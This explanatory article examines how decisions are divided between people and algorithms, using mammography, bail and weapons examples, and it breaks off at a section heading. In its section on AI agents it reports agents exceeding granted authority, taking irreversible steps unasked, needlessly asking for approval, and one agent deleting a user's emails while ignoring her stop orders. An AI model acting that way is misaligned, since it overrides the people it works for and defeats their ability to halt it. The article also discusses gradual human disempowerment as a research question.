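# Human and machine agency in critical decisions, and how people and algorithms can decide together

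## What are human agency and machine agency in a decision?

Human agency and machine agency are the shares that people and computer systems have in deciding what happens. The subject matters most for critical decisions, which have serious effects on someone and are hard or impossible to reverse, such as whether a patient has surgery, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, or whether a missile battery fires. An algorithm here is any procedure by which a computer turns data about a case into a score, a recommendation or an action, from a formula with six terms to a large artificial intelligence (AI) system. People can treat its output as advice, supervise it while it acts, or leave the decision to it entirely. Engineers, psychologists, economists, doctors and lawyers have argued for decades about which of these is best, and for which decisions.

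Agency here has a practical sense that doesn't require intention or consciousness, though philosophers often tie it to them. It consists of five roles in a decision. A person or a machine can fill the first three: setting the goal, which includes deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be; weighing the evidence; and making the choice, which takes effect unless somebody intervenes. In the fourth role, a person may be able to stop or reverse that choice. In the fifth, a person answers for it by giving reasons and bearing the consequences if it goes wrong.

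A village doctor working alone holds all five roles, but they can easily be divided between a person and a machine. With a household thermostat, the householder sets the goal (20 degrees) and can switch the heating off, while the device measures the temperature and chooses when to run the boiler. Answering for the decision is the hardest role to hand to a machine. A program can print reasons, but it cannot lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison, so people and organisations still answer for choices they no longer make.

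### Prediction and judgement

Weighing evidence and setting a goal call for different abilities. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) separates prediction from judgement, which is needed when nobody can write the objective of a decision as code. Estimating how likely cancer is from an image is prediction, and a biopsy (a tissue sample examined under a microscope) will usually show whether cancer is present. Deciding what risk of cancer justifies a biopsy takes judgement, because the answer depends on how much a person minds the needle, the wait and the chance of a missed tumour.

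Whether to do a biopsy depends on both the probability of cancer and the harm of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *M* the harm of missing a cancer and *B* the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. The biopsy is worth doing when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *M*). If a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Two doctors can therefore agree that a patient's risk is 5% and still disagree about the biopsy if they weigh the harms differently, and reading scans more accurately would not settle their disagreement.

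The border between the two can move. Once a hospital has fixed the ratio at 49 to 1, a program can apply it to every patient, replacing what used to be a judgement with code. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, better prediction makes some kinds of human judgement more valuable and others less valuable. They also show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

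### From advice to full automation

There are five common ways to divide the roles between people and algorithms, and a single hospital scan can go through all of them. Suppose a mammogram, a breast X-ray, shows a small bright patch, and a program estimates the probability of cancer at 5%.

Under *advice*, a radiologist (a doctor who reads scans) studies the image and sees the 5%, and nothing happens until she decides whether to order a biopsy.

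Under *veto*, the program enters the biopsy order itself, and the radiologist can block it before it goes out. On a busy afternoon she may never get to the scan, and then the program's choice stands.

Under *deferral*, one party hands a case to the other to decide. The hospital might let the program decide every scan below 1% or above 20% and pass the rest to the radiologist. She would decide this scan, but would never see one at 0.5%.

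Under *supervised automation*, the program makes the decision on every scan and sends out the letters. A radiologist watches the overall figures, checks a sample, and can recall a patient or shut the program down.

Under *full automation*, nobody reviews individual scans. Managers can still cancel the supplier's contract, but no one can catch a mistake about this patient.

| Arrangement | Sets the goal | Weighs the evidence | Makes the choice | Can stop it | Answers for it |
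|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Radiologist and patient | Radiologist and program | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist and hospital |
| Veto | Hospital, through the threshold | Program, then the radiologist if she looks | Program, unless she blocks it | Radiologist, before the order goes out | Radiologist and hospital |
| Deferral | Hospital for the cases the program keeps; radiologist and patient for this one | Program first, then the radiologist | Radiologist for this scan; program for the clear ones | Radiologist, for the scans she receives | Radiologist for this scan; hospital for the rest |
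| Supervised automation | Hospital | Program | Program | Supervising radiologist, often after the letter has gone | Hospital, and the supervisor for the watching |
| Full automation | Hospital | Program | Program | Nobody, for this scan | Hospital, perhaps with the supplier |

The last column shows how people would ordinarily expect blame to be divided, but a court might divide it differently. The table also leaves out the patient's power to refuse a biopsy, which she keeps throughout. That power gives her little protection against a mistaken all-clear, since she has no reason to doubt it.

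Engineers have long used a finer scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It describes ten levels, starting with a computer that offers no help. At levels 2 to 4, the computer lists options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Levels 2 to 5 are all forms of advice, because nothing happens until the person acts. Level 6 is veto, where the computer goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. Level 7 is supervised automation, where the computer acts and then reports. The computer reports less at levels 8 and 9, and level 10 is full automation, where it acts without regard to anyone. Deferral has no single level because it uses a high level of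 automation for easy scans and a low level for hard ones.

The same model applies the scale separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. A mammography program can therefore rank high on analysis and low on choice. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned designers that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Blocking orders is a different job from reading scans, and a radiologist may be worse at it.

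Who decides in practice can also differ from who decides on paper. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if software needs a person's approval before it acts but the approvals are a formality, the software has more autonomy than the policy states. It proposes that auditors record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Auditors would also insert wrong proposals, with the action blocked, to test whether reviewers notice. By that standard, a radiologist who approves several hundred orders an hour with little scrutiny is only formally making the decision.

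### Accuracy, calibration, augmentation and synergy

To compare these arrangements, we have to count right and wrong calls. Take 100 mammograms with a suspicious patch, 18 of which showed cancer. The program gave 20 of the scans a 70% probability of cancer and the other 80 a 5% probability. Fourteen of the 20 showed cancer, as did four of the 80.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Here it is perfect, since 14 out of 20 is 70% and four out of 80 is 5%. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. If the program predicts cancer whenever the probability is above 50%, it is right about 14 scans in the high group and 76 in the low group, so its accuracy is 90%.

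Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. Had the program given 99% and 1% in place of 70% and 5%, its accuracy would still be 90%, but its probabilities would be badly wrong. A hospital that offers a biopsy when the risk is above 2% would then send the 80 low-scoring women home, including four with cancer. With the correct 5% figure, it would have offered all of them a biopsy. Good judgement about risk therefore depends on well-calibrated probabilities. Accuracy also treats missed cancers and false alarms as equally bad. A program that called every one of these scans healthy would be 82% accurate but would find no cancers.

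The radiologist alone is right about 85 of the 100 scans, and with the program's advice she is right about 88. This is augmentation, which means that the person does better with the algorithm than alone. Synergy requires the pair to beat both the person alone and the algorithm alone. The program alone was right about 90 scans, so the pair would have needed at least 91. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would therefore do better to use the program alone. Whether it should also care about other things, such as having a doctor who can answer to the patient, is a separate question.

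Many researchers call synergy "complementarity". *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) gives the condition for it as *L*<sub>HAI</sub> < min{*L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>AI</sub>}, where each *L* is the error of the team, the human or the AI on the same set of cases. In the example, the radiologist makes 15 errors and the program makes 10, so the team must make fewer than 10 to meet the condition.

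They are wary of treating the test as a gold standard, with good reason. The test is relative, so two poor judges can pass by doing slightly better together. People can apply it only once they know the correct answer, so it can't help a radiologist with the scan in front of her. A good overall score can hide worse results for some group of patients. The test also doesn't account for resources such as time, and three more correct scans in a hundred may not justify doubling the time spent on each. The conditions under which synergy is possible are a separate mathematical question.

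### Extending human thought

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that this was a sample of one. Drawing on this record, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, and that computers would strengthen human thinking by doing the routine work in between. People would also handle the very improbable situations for which a program has no routine.

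Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that designers had meant to automate fully but could not, which left human operators doing whatever was infeasible to automate. That description still fits much supervised automation. He did not expect the partnership to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about 15 years for using the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

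Two years later, the engineer Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation more broadly in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example was an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The clerk predicts that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect judges what to do about it.

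Engelbart listed artifacts, language, methods and training as the four means of augmentation. On this view, augmentation improves a trained person together with their tools, concepts and procedures. A hospital that buys a better program but keeps the same training and routines has changed only one of the four.

### How far AI agents now act on their own

Licklider's machines worked in the intervals between human decisions. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through many steps, using other software, and it makes many of the decisions in those intervals itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a November study of 695 documented incidents, describes agents already in use that write and run code, operate other programs' interfaces and pay with stored credentials. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium published in September, finds no system in operation with "full autonomy",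 which it defines as performing all tasks without oversight or control.

People who use AI agents often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every step as impossible for long chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and how reversible the action is, with looser control for agents that have proved reliable.

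Some companies have gone further and automated the approval itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action of the company's Claude agent in place of the user, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. The company announced in October that this would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. In Anthropic's own tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The user still sets the goal and lives with the result, but software weighs the options, chooses the actions and usually decides which ones to stop.

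Businesses are moving the same way, though unevenly. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half said their AI can act on its own. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August survey in which 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems based only on automated tests or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, and such a large drop in one month is probably partly due to differences in who responded.

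Agents do not always keep to the role a person has given them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, counts 52 cases in which an agent stepped outside its role. In one of them, the user wanted recommendations, but the agent changed the work itself. The study also counts 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 in which it asked needlessly. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and controlling software in 6,864 trial runs. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same study, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of runs.

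SmarterArticles also describes an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without it. From her phone, she ordered the agent to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

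## Why should AI extend human judgement instead of replacing it?

Summer Yue noticed her agent deleting her own emails while she could still stop it. Decisions about surgery, jail or weapons mostly affect someone other than the decision-maker, and the person affected often can't stop or undo them. There are six main arguments for keeping people in such decisions. People may know facts that a program lacks. They may understand goals that nobody has managed to write down. They can be held accountable for what they decide. Society may owe the affected person a human decision. Someone has to notice mistakes and repair them. And a society that hands over one decision after another may find that it can't take them back. Each argument faces a serious objection, and only some require a person to review every case.

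### Facts the program lacks

An algorithm works from the data it receives, and people on the spot often know more. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Researchers now use *broken-leg case* for any case in which a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. If some critical decisions depend on such facts, and people can tell which facts are decisive, then taking people out of those decisions loses useful knowledge.

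*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by the physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But trials and guidelines "skew toward the populations studied", and many patients have several illnesses at once, difficult circumstances at home, or goals that no trial measured. A drug that needs weekly blood tests is a poor choice for someone who can't get to the clinic, even if it is otherwise the best option.

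The weaker premise is that people can tell which facts are decisive. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. In the earlier mammogram example, the radiologist with the program's advice got two fewer scans right than the program alone. This could happen if she corrected four of its mistakes but changed six of its right answers to wrong ones. Even if all four corrections rested on something real that the program had missed, letting her overrule it would still have reduced the hospital's accuracy.

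Programs can also acquire facts missing from a patient's file. In one set of patient examinations described by Medical Economics, AI earned favourable ratings for taking a medical history 85% of the time, against 50% for physicians. Doctors have usually learned these missing facts by talking to the patient, so this part of their advantage may not last. The argument that doctors know things the program doesn't is much stronger for a doctor who has met the patient than for one who sees only the same image as the program.

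### Goals that are hard to measure

A program needs a measurable target. If it is trained on biopsy results, it gets good at finding cancer, but the patient wants a longer and healthier life. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a biopsy can't reliably tell these from the dangerous ones. The program could therefore keep improving on its target while leading more women to have treatment that does them no good. The argument from values generalises from such cases: programs optimise measurable stand-ins for a goal, and in critical decisions the stand-in leaves out something that matters, so someone who understands the real goal has to decide.

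The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers the work of a judge or a therapist, even if computers could do it. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed that people confided in it. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) between *reckoning*, the calculation at which AI excels, and *judgement*, which requires being committed to getting the world right and caring what happens in it.

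In *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum warn that people could come to see "right" as simply the correct result of a calculation. They argue that judgement also draws on imagination and empathy, which give it a moral side that calculation lacks.

One objection is that people use stand-ins too. Hospital managers can harm patients by pursuing better waiting-time figures, with no computer involved. And when a stand-in is written down, other people can read and dispute it. A patient may never learn how her doctor weighed the harms of a biopsy, but if her hospital publishes a 2% threshold, she can at least object that it is too high.

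Language models also have a gap between target and goal, even though they can discuss a patient's hopes and fears in ordinary words. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is another stand-in. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, the risky ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written for them, then regretted it because the words weren't really theirs. The researchers acknowledge that people may simply want to defer. Even so, approval in the moment is a poor guide to whether someone will later stand by a decision.

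### Someone who can answer for the decision

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the *responsibility gap* in 2004. People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they control it and can foresee what it will do. If the machine keeps learning from experience, Matthias argued, they may be unable to predict its behaviour even in principle, and then it is unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the problem to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers didn't intend it, the commander couldn't foresee it, and punishing the machine would mean nothing. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

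The argument from answerability has three premises: somebody must answer for a serious harm, a machine can't, and a person can fairly answer only for a decision they controlled. Its conclusion is that a person should control the decision.

Parsons and Rodman argue that as diagnosis passes to AI, the main reason to have doctors is their lasting role of "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They argue that a doctor who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. That is plausible, but accountability can also make decisions worse, since a doctor who fears being sued may order tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. The American College of Physicians similarly tells doctors to treat AI output as an input to their judgement and never a substitute for it, according to epocrates'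 *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). It also holds doctors responsible for the ethical risks of biased algorithms and lost skills.

The argument can go wrong at that last step. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having had much control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left surprised pilots to fly the aircraft by hand. Much of the blame went to the pilots. A radiologist with a veto over several hundred biopsy orders an hour is in a similar position. Her name on an order formally fills the responsibility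 gap, even though she had no real chance to catch the mistake.

Parsons and Rodman partly anticipate this when they say that a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. By that test, the radiologist with the veto doesn't own her decisions, and the hospital would have to give her more time or stop holding her responsible.

The hospital could instead accept liability for every reading the program makes, which would give an injured patient compensation and someone to sue. Employers already pay for harm that their employees do at work, and manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even when nobody foresaw the particular accident. Liability of this kind closes much of Matthias's gap but less of Sparrow's, because paying damages for a massacre does not make the payer guilty of it.

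Keeping a person in control may also reduce accuracy. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* covers a piece in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that AI could give better care than doctors alone or doctors using AI. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. That is no doubt true, but it doesn't address how many extra mistakes patients should accept in exchange for having a doctor who is accountable.

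### Being owed a human decision

Even if the program is more accurate and the hospital or court has agreed to answer for it, some people would still object to a machine sending a person to prison. They argue that anyone with serious power over a person owes that person recognition as well as a correct result, and that a human being must decide because only someone who understands from the inside what prison or death means can give that recognition. A political version of the argument is that a machine's decision would lack legitimacy, because citizens have authorised judges and officials, but not software, to use force on their behalf.

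The Catholic Church has become a prominent advocate of this view. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a 30 October address to a meeting on AI at the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools and not persons, and that they have no body, feel no joy or pain, and don't know from the inside what responsibility is. In his view, giving them legal personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". He also said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and warned that putting someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database can reduce them to a piece of data.

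Pope Leo's practical demands are milder than "never delegate" suggests. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", but an official can oversee a program without making each decision. The address goes further only on killing. Leo called for steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and recalled Pope Francis's 2024 statement that nobody should let a machine choose to take a human life. He said that perhaps the most urgent need was for institutions, especially international ones, through which people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm.

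The case against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on religious premises. In an August statement, the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross called machines targeting humans autonomously a "moral red line" that the world was dangerously close to crossing (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq found no convincing general justification for such a right. Like machines, human officials can be opaque and biased, and they sort people into categories. Huq instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality. Whether the law already grants a right to human review is a separate question.

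Huq's doubts are persuasive for much everyday administration. A benefits officer who spends 40 seconds on a file and sends a form letter hasn't recognised the applicant as a person in any way that matters. Using a program that gave specific reasons, with a human hearing on appeal, might show the applicant more respect. Someone who has faced prejudice from officials might even prefer the program. The doubts are less persuasive for killing and for criminal punishment. A criminal sentence is partly a way for a community to condemn what someone did, and it is hard to see how software could condemn anyone. A cancer diagnosis doesn't involve condemnation, and many patients would presumably care most about whether it was right.

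### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Every decision-maker makes mistakes, and human judgement is needed to correct them. A careless doctor harms her own patients, but a fault in a program that a hundred hospitals use will recur in all of them until someone notices. To notice and correct it, people must be able to form a view without the program and have the power to overrule it. Without both, mistakes will last longer and do more harm. A 2026 framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) gives this as a reason for training future doctors to have independent clinical expertise, so that they can oversee the technology as it becomes more capable. Leo XIV makes a related point in his address, that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences people can't foresee or control.

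AI agents can produce too much work for people to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they have started building tools to monitor the agents instead. Software can also do some of the checking better than people, as Anthropic's automated check on agents' commands did in the company's tests. But a checker built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems, so people still have to test the checker.

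Auditing a sample is the natural compromise, but it finds few of the individual mistakes. Suppose a program reads 30,000 scans a year and gets 1% of them, or 300, wrong. If an auditor rechecks 300 scans chosen at random and recognises every mistake she sees, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Once she finds one, the hospital can look for the cause. But she should expect to find only three of the 300 wrong readings, and the other 297 patients get no benefit unless the hospital goes back to their scans in time.

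Audits work well for mistakes that people can still correct, such as a wrongly refused loan, but they do little for the first people harmed by an irreversible mistake. In those cases, a check before the action is far more useful than one after it, provided that the person or program checking can detect the error.

### When many reasonable delegations add up

Each argument so far concerns a single decision or program. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what happens when people hand over a great many decisions, each for a good reason. Their argument doesn't depend on AI seeking power.

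"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does this work, governments and firms lose much of their reason to look after people. Competition speeds up the change, because a firm or country that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't.

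The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers need little tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. People could end up prosperous but with little say or, at worst, unable to secure basic necessities.

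A loss of human influence is a catastrophe only if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that humanity is permanently disempowered only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on machines or a temporary loss of control is not enough. A practical test for delegating any decision to AI is therefore whether people could still reverse the delegation in ten years.

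One detailed reply, the rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that some people would keep power. People own the machines, so they would receive the income from AI labour, and governments could tax it. The reply considers a small group of very powerful owners and officials more likely. It estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI (AI that does what people want) is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could increase human control in practice.

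This is a good objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose influence, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares in an AI company. Ownership and taxation also depend on a state to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would keep serving their citizens. The two sides agree more than they seem to about what could happen to most people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story leaves out politics. In it, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people who felt threatened by a technology have organised against it and sometimes changed its course. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke conflict well before the slide is complete. The public might not win, but conflict makes a smooth and unnoticed decline less likely.

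Experts take the danger seriously, for different reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists loss of human agency through delegated decisions among its risks. One anonymous participant imagined people handing most decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies, which would weaken people's thinking and give the companies' owners more influence. Another participant put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% on current trends and 5% with practical countermeasures, citing gradual disempowerment as one reason.

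Usage data so far show some worrying habits, but they don't show people generally handing their judgement over to AI. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of them. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions they studied appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Such potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

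Figures on how people divide work with the assistant suggest the opposite. Anthropic classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation, whereas automation had the larger share in its previous report. PPC Land puts augmentation at 53% for February 2026. Augmentation here means only that the person and the AI worked together, whether or not the person did better as a result. The figures also leave out much of the work that agents do outside the chat window. The argument is about whether firms and governments will keep needing people, which counts of conversations can't measure.

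### Which arguments need a person in every case?

| Argument | When a person should decide the individual case | What people must do about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | When the person has decisive facts that the program can't get | Find out which cases these are |
| Values | When the affected person's own goals could change the answer | Choose the target and revise it |
| Answerability | When answering fairly requires having reasoned about the case | Explain the system, pay for its harm and change it |
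| Dignity and legitimacy | For killing and criminal punishment, and perhaps more | Provide reasons, a hearing and an appeal |
| Correction | Before an irreversible step, if the person can catch the error | Audit samples and keep the power to stop the program |
| Collective control | Never for this reason alone | Keep delegations reversible |

The entries for knowledge and correction will change as programs improve, but the entries for dignity don't depend on what programs can do, so people who argue from dignity tend to speak of red lines. The answerability row is the most disputed. Parsons and Rodman would have a clinician reason about each treatment decision, while someone who cares mainly about compensation and deterrence could accept a hospital that answers for the whole system. Leo XIV's position falls in both columns, because he calls for a human to make the choice in every killing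 and for effective oversight of other decisions about life and freedom.

Collective control differs from the other reasons for keeping people involved, because having a person in every case may do nothing to preserve it. A country could employ someone to approve each decision an AI program makes and still lose the ability to run its hospitals or courts without the program. The country would do better to let the program handle routine cases while keeping enough trained people, records and legal authority to take the work back.

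These arguments allow a good deal of automation in reading mammograms. A hospital could let a program clear the lowest-risk scans if it audited the results, answered for the mistakes and kept enough radiologists to take over. The woman with a 5% risk should still talk to a doctor, because whether to have the biopsy depends partly on what she wants. The arguments allow much less automation when an army is choosing whom to kill, because the act is irreversible and the arguments from dignity and answerability both apply fully.

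## What is the case for letting the machine decide alone?

Keeping a person in charge of a critical decision can mean accepting more mistakes in return for accountability or a human hearing. Psychologists were already measuring these extra mistakes by the 1940s. The case for letting machines decide alone starts with their finding that, in many fields, a simple formula predicts at least as well as trained experts.

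### Formulas and experts

Paul Meehl's broken-leg example comes from *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), but most of the book's evidence counts against the experts. Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the facts and forms an overall judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule turns the facts into a forecast, for instance by adding points for a prisoner's age and earlier convictions. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as whether a student would get good marks or a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

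*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison between experts and formulas with 136 studies from psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they performed about equally well. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, perhaps because vivid impressions are hard to weigh against dull facts.

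The formula's advantage was usually modest. But even if it only matches human judgment, there is reason to use it, because it costs almost nothing to run and can process a year's cases in an afternoon.

These studies tested how well people and formulas weigh evidence. People still had to gather much of that evidence, and a formula's inputs can include a doctor's impression, such as a rating of how ill the patient looks. People also chose what to predict. The results therefore support letting a formula weigh the evidence, but handing over the rest of the decision requires further arguments.

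### Noise

Simple rules do well partly because they give the same answer to the same file every time, while people don't. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the title word for unwanted variation between judgements that should agree. They describe an insurance company where underwriters separately priced the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Some people are consistently stricter than others, some react strongly to a detail that colleagues ignore, and the same person may judge differently on another day.

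Noise adds to error in the same way as bias, which is the average mistake in one direction. If we measure error by squaring each mistake and taking the mean, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Take a woman whose true risk of breast cancer is 5%. Half of a hospital's radiologists would put it at 1% and the other half at 9%. Their average is exactly right, so they have no bias, but each of them is wrong by four points and the mean squared error is 16. A program that always says 7% has a bias of two points and no noise, so its error is only 4. If the hospital offers a biopsy above 2%, the program will always offer her one. With the radiologists, it depends on who is on duty.

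Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) showed that consistency alone can make judgements more accurate. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The formulas contained no information that the psychologists lacked, but they applied each psychologist's own policy in the same way every time.

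People can reduce noise without a machine by averaging. If four radiologists judged the woman's scan independently, the noise term would fall from 16 to 4, and their average would be as good as the program. Few hospitals could afford that for every scan. Good judgement can also be mistaken for noise. Two judges who treat similar files differently may have noticed a difference between the defendants that the files don't record.

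### Would a program choose better than a judge?

That possibility makes it hard to compare judges with programs. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt, and uses records of more than 700,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law at the time required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from the current charge and past record.

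Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, letting the program choose whom to jail reduced missed court appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. The researchers also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

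But they knew the outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released, since someone in jail can't miss court. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Suppose two men have identical files, but one came to the hearing with his family and the other shouted threats. The judge releases the first and jails the second. When the first man returns to court, the program predicts from his record that the second would have too. It could then recommend releasing people whom the judge had good reason to hold.

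The researchers avoided part of the problem by using the differences between judges. Courts in the city assigned cases more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 people, and the lenient one releases 900 and the strict one 800. The program then picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail hypothetically. That leaves 800 released, as many as under the strict judge, and every outcome is known because the lenient judge released them all. If fewer of the program's 800 missed court than of the strict judge's 800, the program chose better, as it did in the New York data.

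This clever test makes it hard to explain the whole result by what judges could see in the courtroom. But it covers only the decision to jail more people from a group already released. The headline figures come from re-ranking everyone, including people whom every judge might have jailed, so they still depend on estimates of what those people would have done if released. The gains are also simulated, because the program never decided a case.

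Medicine has the same problem. When a radiologist sends a woman home without a biopsy, the hospital may learn of a missed cancer only years later or from another hospital.

### The 2026 dispute over doctors

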